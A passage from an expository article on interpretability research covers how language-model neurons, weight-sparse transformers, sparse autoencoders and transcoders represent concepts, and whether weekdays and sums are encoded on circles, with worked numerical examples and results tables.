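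But other neurons were associated with more than one final digit. One in layer 20 scored 0.91 for sums ending in 6 and 0.92 for sums ending in 7, so by itself it is a poor guide to which of the two digits the model is about to write. Another had an effect on sums ending in 7 when its activation was negative, and a weaker association with sums ending in 6 when its activation was positive. Neurons in Llama can take either sign, and Arora and colleagues describe each sign separately, so a single neuron can have two meanings even if each sign matches only one concept.

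The descriptions of these neurons also left out what they do when the network adds numbers. The automatic label for the neuron that scored 0.99 for sums ending in 7 is about the format of years. Perhaps the neuron also responds to the 7 in "2017", in which case it has a single broader meaning that the label doesn't capture.

In another experiment, the model had to give the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons had effects that depended strongly on the language, but the researchers found none that controlled the output language by itself. They also found no neuron for "opposite" that was important on every prompt. Each language had only six prompts, so some of the matches may be accidental. Still, there may be no single "French neuron" to find, because many neurons can track a concept without any one of them controlling how the model uses it.

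These results are therefore closest to the kind of sparse code Barlow proposed for the brain. But the neuron that makes the model answer with a capital comes close to standing for one concept, and the language of a text involves far more than a handful of neurons.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. The number of connections is a bigger obstacle to reading an algorithm from the circuit. When the team started from the 1,000 most important neurons and removed connections instead of neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. Their circuits also include only MLP neurons, so they don't show how attention moves information between words.

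One clear advantage of neurons over dictionary features is that they are parts of the model itself, so they introduce no reconstruction error. The difference between the two may be smaller than it seems, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many learned features are essentially individual neurons.

### Training networks to have interpretable units

Instead of looking for clean neurons in an ordinary network, one can try to train a network that has more of them. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, was an early attempt at this by Elhage and others in 2022. It replaces the usual nonlinearity in an MLP with

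$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

so that neurons in the same layer compete. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an activation of 3.8. If the inputs are 4, 4, 0 and 0, the first two have activations of only 2.0 each. Spreading a concept over several neurons weakens it, which gives training a reason to use one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, describe the outcome as a larger share of neurons that respond to a single human concept, with no loss in how well the model predicts text. But Elhage and his colleagues also saw signs that the change made some concepts easier to find by hiding others, perhaps in small activations that a later normalisation step restored.

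Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restrict the weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many coordinates. The restriction also gives the residual stream meaningful axes, which it normally lacks, because rotating it would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

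To see whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when every other part of the model was held at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuit was also necessary.

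The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark the model writes. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

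This comes close to the old hope of reading an algorithm from the weights. A second circuit shows how such a reading can predict a model's errors. The circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close an unnested list with two. Both predictions were right, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

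The units are cleaner, but when the researchers checked the parts of the string circuit on all kinds of code, only some had exactly one meaning. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues wonder whether a little superposition within small groups of units is useful to a network, or whether wider models would get rid of it.

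Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested individual weights in these models. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A weight passed if, on new text, restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model, 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in a small standard language model. Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights did not reliably pass. Some of these may have little effect on predictions, because about a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models passed.

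Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed model size, increasing sparsity makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. They have therefore started to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to end a string with a single quotation mark when it had begun with a double one.

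## Learned features as a replacement for neurons

Training sparse models is an indirect way to interpret a network that already exists. A more common approach is to leave the network unchanged and redefine its units. In the earlier example of two neurons with activations $n_1 = 2a + b$ and $n_2 = a + 2b$, neither neuron matches a concept, but a new unit defined as $(2n_1 - n_2)/3$ always equals the strength of concept A. The concept is spread over both neurons but matches a single unit in the new basis.

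This calculation requires knowing how the neurons mix the concepts, and it doesn't work if a layer is in superposition. Dictionary learning searches for the directions automatically, assuming that only a few concepts are present in any one input. The units it finds are called dictionary features. Unlike neurons, they aren't parts of the network, so a researcher who finds a feature for "French" still has to show that something in the network corresponds to it.

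### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a layer's activation vector $x$ and tries to reproduce it from a long list of feature activations $f_i$, most of which are zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define it as

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder vector $e_i$ and the bias $b_i$ determine when a feature is active. The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$, and $c$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

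$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity that favours descriptions with few active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder vector.

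For example, let $x$ be 3 times a "French" direction plus 2 times a "law" direction, both of length 1. A dictionary that contains both directions can reproduce $x$ exactly with two active features and a penalty of $5\lambda$. Later designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest activations, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature.

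A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It reads the vector $x$ that enters an MLP and predicts the vector $y$ that leaves it, for example with

$$\hat y = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

An autoencoder describes the activity at one place in the network, whereas a transcoder replaces a step of the computation. The transcoder's features have incoming and outgoing weights, as neurons do, so a researcher can trace how features in one layer affect features in the next.

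### Features compared with neurons

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

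Some features matched quite abstract concepts. One fired on misspelled variable names in three programming languages, division by zero and invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers held this feature at three times its maximum activation while the model read correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they held it at a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. These tests cover both what activates the feature and how it affects the model's predictions, although the imposed values were far outside the normal range.

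To see whether the features were just copies of neurons, the researchers took a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary and correlated each one with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, then wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. It also rated, from 0 to 3, how well descriptions fitted the text that activated each unit, and the features again scored higher.

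The low correlations are weaker evidence against neurons than they seem, because the residual stream adds up the outputs of many layers. If ten neurons each detected a rare concept in a different tenth of its cases, a feature that combined them would correlate with each at only about 0.32. The interpretability scores are better evidence, but they mostly concern precision, since Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. Larger dictionaries also had many unused features. In the largest, about 65% of features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

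In 2024, Julien Colin and others reported three experiments in which 560 participants also found directions learned from a whole layer of an image network easier to interpret than single neurons, especially in the deepest layers.

### Splitting, absorption and different dictionaries

Different dictionaries for the same layer often contain different features, which is evidence against treating those features as the network's real units. In feature splitting, for example, a small dictionary might have one feature for rivers, while a larger one has separate features for European rivers, Asian rivers and rivers in flood. Each version can be interpretable, and we can't tell from the loss which level of detail the network uses. In 2025, Patrick Leask and others compared dictionaries of different sizes and argued that no size gives a complete list of basic units. Larger dictionaries contained information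 that smaller ones lacked, but many of their features were combinations of simpler ones.

In feature absorption, a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose that a layer represents the word "snake" as $u + v$, where $u$ stands for "starts with s", $v$ stands for "snake", and the two directions are perpendicular with length 1. A faithful dictionary would activate one feature for $u$ and one for $v$, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature along $u + v$ reconstructs the word equally well with a penalty of $\sqrt2\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a "starts with s" feature that fires on most words that start with s but not on "snake". Absorption lowers the feature's recall but not its precision, so anyone who looked only at the texts that activate it would miss the exception.

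The features in a dictionary also depend on the random weights from which training starts. According to Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different starting weights and found that they learned mostly different features. A feature that appears in only one run could still describe the activity usefully, but it is a poor candidate for a neural analog because we have no reason to think that the network relies on that direction more than on the one another run would have found.

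### Recovering units that are already known

Nobody knows the true units of an ordinary language model, so researchers have tested dictionaries on data whose true units are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-coordinate vectors, each the sum of about 20 directions from a fixed set of 3,200. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these vectors, giving each the correct number of features and level of activity.

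When all the directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds of autoencoder recovered almost none, although their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variance. One of these kinds matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, every kind's reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. The TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

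The test is hard because 20 of the 3,200 concepts were active at once, and the theory of superposition gives a rough limit of $d/\log n$, or about 12 for 100 dimensions. But the near-perfect TopK result shows that the information could be recovered. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well from the wrong features.

A test on real language had a similar result. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories. In each MLP, they set all but the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons to zero. This made the neurons much easier to interpret. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell whether an input activated the neuron with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well. Guessing would score 50%.

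The researchers could then treat these neurons as the true units and test whether other methods found them. They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features, 8 of them active at a time. They measured the cosine similarity between the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream and the closest vector in each dictionary.

| | Error in reproducing the layer's output | Average similarity to the true vectors |
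|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| Autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Random directions | – | about 0.24 |

The last row shows the result expected if both sets of 8,192 vectors pointed in random directions. Although the autoencoder's error was under 4%, its similarity of 0.465 corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees. The transcoder did much better, as expected, because it was trained on both the MLP's input and output and had the same form as the MLP. Even so, its average match was far from exact. That average could also combine neurons that the transcoder copied almost perfectly with neurons that it missed.

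Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a related experiment on Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary small language model from Google. They trained new MLPs to copy one of its MLPs. A copy with as many neurons as the original closely reproduced 73% of the original's neurons, and a copy half as wide reproduced 28%. The narrowest copy, an eighth of the width, reproduced under 1% of the neurons but accounted for about 85% of the variance in the original MLP's output.

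### Dictionaries with random parts

If a dictionary's scores depend on whether it found real units, a dictionary with random vectors should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks* by training autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B in three versions. They kept the decoder vectors at their random starting values in one version and the encoder vectors at theirs in another. In the third, the decoder vectors could change, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values had to stay at 0.8 or above.

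The interpretability score was again how often a language model could tell from a feature's description whether a text activated that feature. The autoencoder that stayed near its random start scored 0.87, and a fully trained one scored 0.90. The near-random version also did as well as the trained one at causal editing, in which researchers try to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

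One test measured how well a single feature could detect a given concept. At one sparsity setting, a dictionary with a completely random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. A dictionary with a random encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that happen to correlate with almost any concept, so larger dictionaries tend to score higher on this kind of test.

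The completely fixed versions did clearly worse on other tests. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on causal editing, while the trained autoencoder explained 85% and scored about 0.73. Only about 30% of the features with random encoders scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

The version that scored 0.87 is also less random than it sounds. A decoder vector can move to $0.8r + 0.6t$, where $t$ is any direction perpendicular to its starting value $r$, and still have a similarity of 0.8 to $r$. Its similarity to $t$ is then 0.6, and $t$ can be learned in training. The encoder was trained without this constraint, and the interpretability score depends only on when a feature fires. The experiment therefore shows that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature's direction is one the network uses, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries have learned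 nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Neurons as the baseline

Random dictionaries and the network's own neurons are both useful comparisons for learned features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applied a standard set of autoencoder tests to ordinary MLP neurons. It also tested keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token, which makes the neurons as sparse as dictionary features. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Higher scores are better, except for absorption.

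| | Autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Absorption | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Separating correlated concepts | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With weak activations removed, neurons are almost as easy to describe as dictionary features, and they don't show absorption. In Llama 3.1 8B, the interpretability scores after this removal were 0.81 for the ten most active neurons and 0.82 for the autoencoder. Dictionary features were better at separating correlated concepts, such as a person's gender and profession, but Ye and colleagues found the separation scores very unstable.

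The last column, from a model with random weights, makes all of these results less impressive. That model has learned no concepts, yet it scored 0.80 at detecting them, higher than the ten most active neurons of the trained model. A random layer still passes on information about which words are in the text, and a classifier can use it. So the benchmark shows that neurons and learned features do about equally well on undemanding tests.

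One of the researchers also sorted 50 random units of each kind without knowing where they came from. The researcher looked at the ten texts that activated each unit most and decided whether the unit responded to surface patterns such as particular words, responded to concepts, or had no clear pattern.

| | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
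| Ten most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The number of units that matched concepts was similar for all four kinds of unit. Transcoders had the most interpretable units overall, mainly because more of their units responded to surface patterns. With one judge and 50 units of each kind, only large differences would be reliable. Dictionary learning is supposed to produce interpretable units, but 70% of the autoencoder's features had no clear pattern.

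Most of the transcoder's features were unlike any neuron, even though the features and neurons had similar scores. Ye and colleagues compared the vectors that neurons and transcoder features add to the output, and found only 527 close matches (a cosine similarity above 0.9) among 9,216 neurons and 16,384 features. Two thirds of the features had a similarity below 0.3 to every neuron. Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether the transcoder had separated the neurons' mixed meanings into simpler parts or had introduced units that the model doesn't have.

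### Transcoder features that are neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that matches between neurons and transcoder features are much more important than such counts suggest. They first had to decide what a neuron's own encoder and decoder vectors are. In most current models, a neuron's activation is $\sigma(g)u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the MLP's input. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is approximately

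$$gu = \tfrac14\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

The activation is strongly positive when the input lies along the sum of the neuron's two weight vectors and strongly negative when it lies along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for each sign, and use the sum and the difference as their encoder vectors. The decoder vector is what the neuron adds to the MLP's output.

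A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.7, to the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. Such matches don't arise by chance, because random directions in these models rarely have a similarity above 0.1. In most of the transcoders examined, the matching features formed a cluster clearly separate from the rest.

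They looked at 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B's layers, neuron features made up only 7% of one dictionary but 53% of the features active on a typical token, because they fire much more often than other features. This explains how Ye and colleagues could find few matches in a dictionary even if matching features made up a large share of those active on a typical token.

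The claim in the paper's summary that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers is true of some transcoders but not others. With a threshold of 0.7, the average share over the second half of the layers ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders. With a threshold of 0.6, the share in a layer two thirds of the way through the model ranged from 38% to 83%. The share was usually lower in the first half of the layers.

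In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as the neuron it matched, on a subset of the same contexts. This fits the results of another comparison, in which a language model was given ten excerpts for each of two units and had to match a new excerpt to the right unit. The model did about as well for neurons as for transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when they came from the whole range of activations. Neurons' weaker activations may therefore explain much of their low scores in earlier comparisons.

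### Which features come back, and which match the computation

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors.

| Features in the dictionary | Stable | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
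| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features reappeared in the second run. Increasing the dictionary from 32,000 to 1 million features raised the number of reproducible features to only 22,000. The layer has 20,480 neurons if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, so even the largest dictionary yielded about as many reproducible features as the layer already had neurons.

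In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, training turned the encoder vectors of neuron features almost perpendicular to their random starting values. The encoder vectors of the other features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting values, and many had barely moved. This makes the high scores that Korznikov and colleagues found for partly random dictionaries less surprising, because many features in ordinary dictionaries also stay near their random start.

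The features a transcoder learns can depend heavily on how its encoder is initialized. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder vectors along neurons' directions instead of random ones, the transcoder reached the same loss faster, but 92% of its features had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after random initialization. If dictionaries with the same loss can differ this much, the loss doesn't determine which units are right.

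However, the pattern of stability depends on the type of transcoder. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable ones, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. That leaves at least 54,000 stable features that match no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these features, which are the main evidence against the view that all stable transcoder features come from neurons.

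Another test asks whether a feature matches the MLP's computation. The Jacobian of an MLP is a table that shows how much each coordinate of the output changes when each coordinate of the input changes slightly. An active transcoder feature contributes the product of its decoder and encoder vectors to the transcoder's own Jacobian:

$$J = \sum_{\text{active } i} d_i\, e_i^\top$$

We can compare the two tables by treating each as one long vector and computing their cosine similarity. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder and the MLP was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. In late layers of the larger Gemma models, keeping an equal number of the MLP's own neurons gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the whole transcoder.

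This is good evidence that the other features give little information about how the MLP responds to small changes. It doesn't cover large changes, such as replacing "French" with "German", where a feature might be more informative. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only this first-order match and didn't check it under interventions.

They also replaced the MLPs of several models with either transcoders or the most active neurons, to see which changed the models' predictions less. Neurons alone did badly. With a learned linear correction, they did better than transcoders, although they reconstructed the activity less well. The comparison gave the neurons an advantage, because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve the model's predictions but used the public transcoders as they were. The result still suggests that some of what a transcoder reconstructs has no effect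 on the model's predictions.

All of these results come from base models (those not trained to follow instructions) with at most 27 billion parameters, and mostly from English text. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied strong activations on single tokens, so they could have missed concepts that depend on many weak activations or on a pattern across several words. They also relied on automated measures of interpretability and ran no systematic study with people.

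### Where transcoders find concepts that neurons lack

On a set of 113 tasks such as detecting sentiment, toxicity or a programming language, single neurons did at least as well on average as single transcoder features in every model tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons did better on 79 tasks and worse on 15. The few tasks on which transcoder features did better mostly involved a particular two-word phrase.

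Shabalin and Piotrowski built a test from 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "public health" and "social security". For each phrase, half the examples contained the whole phrase, and the other half contained only one of its words. They selected the unit in the first six layers that best separated the two halves. They then found the text that activated this unit most strongly in a large sample of web pages, and checked whether it contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the phrases when the units were transcoder features, and for none when they were neurons.

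The paper also reports a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons on this test, which would make them excellent detectors. But its detailed results show AUCs of 0.85 to 0.89 for single neurons, depending on the layer, and 0.98 to 0.99 only for groups of eight. Even a high AUC could occur with a match rate of zero, because every test example contains at least one of the phrase's words. A neuron could respond a little to "public health" and much more to "vaccine", and the examples would not reveal it.

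The success of groups of eight neurons suggests that the layer represents these phrases as combinations of neurons. A single transcoder feature can then match a phrase that no single neuron matches, but how often this happens depends heavily on how the transcoder was built. In Qwen 3 4B, the match rate was 21.7% with one training method and 2.6% with another, although their AUCs were similar. Having more neurons may also help. Gemma 4 26B-A4B splits much of each MLP into 128 parts and uses only a few per token, which gives each layer about nine times as many neurons as in Gemma 3 4B. Its neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases.

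In a smaller example, the researchers asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and looked at which neurons in layer 22 were active on that word. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general and to the word "color", and a third to similar strings of letters, such as "ted" and "teddy". None of them is a neuron for "red", but "red" is the obvious concept that fits all three.

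A TopK transcoder for the same model had two features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". The decoder vector of one was close to a mixture of four neurons:

$$d \approx 0.68\,n_{\text{red, transparent}} + 0.38\,n_{\text{colours}} + 0.15\,n_{\text{rid, rip}} + 0.09\,n_{\text{r}}$$

The labels describe what each neuron responds to. This mixture of neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the feature's vector, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The feature also responds to only a distinct group of the inputs that strongly activate the first neuron, and not to "transparent", "visible" or "display". Dictionary learning is meant to find features like this, where a single unit represents a concept that the network spreads over several neurons.

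In another transcoder for the same layer, from Google's public Gemma Scope collection, the features that mattered for the same prompt were instead close copies of the three neurons. One of them responded to both "red" and "transparent", like the neuron it matched. Shabalin and Piotrowski take the TopK result as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate a neuron's meanings, but are unsure whether the model itself represents "red" in this way.

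## Concepts spread over curves, subspaces and relations

The transcoder feature for "red" was a single direction, though it mixed neurons. Some other concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Days, numbers and positions in a line of text come in a fixed order, and a network that works with them has to represent how each value relates to the others. A list of active concepts also leaves out the relations that sentences describe, such as who bit whom.

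### Seven days on a circle

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and suppose a layer places day $d$ at the point

$$p_d = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

The days then lie on a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, and adding two days means rotating by 102.9 degrees:

$$p_{d+2} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{4\pi}{7} & -\sin\frac{4\pi}{7}\\ \sin\frac{4\pi}{7} & \cos\frac{4\pi}{7}\end{pmatrix} p_d$$

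This takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday, so the network needs no extra rule for the end of the week.

Neither coordinate matches a useful concept by itself. The first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The second is different for every day, but sorting the days by it gives the order Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday.

A neuron that reads from the circle can still match a single day. Tuesday's point has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.62 with Monday's and Wednesday's points, and a negative value with the other four. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_{\text{Tue}}\cdot x - 0.7)$ is therefore active only on Tuesday.

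This neuron is a neural analog of "Tuesday", but nothing about it shows that Tuesday comes after Monday. That order is in the arrangement of all seven points. If a network had the same seven points in a scrambled order, seven neurons could still each pick out one day, but rotating by 102.9 degrees would no longer add two days.

A ring of directions doesn't show by itself that a network represents an order, since the toy model of superposition stored five unrelated concepts as a pentagon. The evidence is stronger if days that are neighbours on the ring are also neighbours in the calendar. Seven days can be arranged in 360 different rings, so the correct one is unlikely to arise by chance.

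### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such shapes with sparse autoencoders. They first defined when a representation with several dimensions is irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split into simpler ones. A representation is reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of places might, or into parts that are never active together, like separate directions for breeds of dog. The weekday circle is irreducible because each coordinate limits what the other can be. Real activations fit these definitions only roughly, so the researchers scored how closely each candidate fit them.

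An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many features that point in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped features by the similarity of their decoder vectors and examined the activity that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all among the 28 top-ranked groups out of 1,000. They also found circles for days and months in the language model Mistral 7B.

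One test of whether models use the circles was to ask them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the calculation.

They then intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B at the word for the starting day or month. They moved the activity in the circle's plane to the point for a different day or month and set the rest of that layer's activity at that word to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

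These interventions are good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle. They don't show that the models compute the answer by rotation, because a model could also convert the day to a number and add.

### Nothing much between the days

If the circle were continuous, points between Monday and Tuesday might stand for times on Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" shifted the activity towards Tuesday.

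Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

The model also predicted an hour, for example when a train leaves on Wednesday. Moving the activity halfway to the next day on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day, but in a different direction.

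Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. With sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activity moved towards the centre of the circle but mostly stayed in line with one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the points for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days equally. After the researchers subtracted these shifts, seven separate clusters remained.

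Moving the activity steadily around the circle in an early layer changed the model's predictions little near each day and quickly in between. Part of this step-like pattern comes from the output scores for the names of the days. The days are also discrete, so the result may not hold for continuous quantities such as colour. For weekdays, though, "seven states in calendar order" is a better description than "a continuous ring". The order may simply reflect which days occur in similar contexts in the training text.

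### Adding instead of rotating

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B rotates the circle to answer questions about days, months and hours. They used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the starting point with the amount to add. This happens in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the question. But they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs.

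To find the month six months after August, the model seems to do ordinary addition first, getting 14 from 6 and 8, and then convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the August question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The activity also differed between sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March.

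The model sometimes computes the correct sum but gives the wrong month. For questions it answered incorrectly, such as "What month is twenty months after October?", copying the model's activity into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

These results are consistent with the earlier interventions, which changed the starting day, but they count against the claim that the circle is the basic unit of the whole calculation. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral might work differently.

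### The 28 addition neurons

The model does use circles to add, but their periods fit decimal numbers instead of the calendar. On a circle with period $T$, the sum $s$ lies at $(\cos 2\pi s/T,\ \sin 2\pi s/T)$, so sums that differ by a multiple of $T$ share a point. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) had already reported periods including 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 and traced them to particular neurons.

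Suppose the correct sum is 22. The table shows how similar its points are to those of other sums, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

| Possible answer | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 122 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

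The circle with period 100 hardly separates 22 from 23, but the circle with period 2 puts them on opposite sides. The circles with longer periods separate 22 from 42. No circle separates 22 from 122, because every period divides 100. This would explain why the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14.

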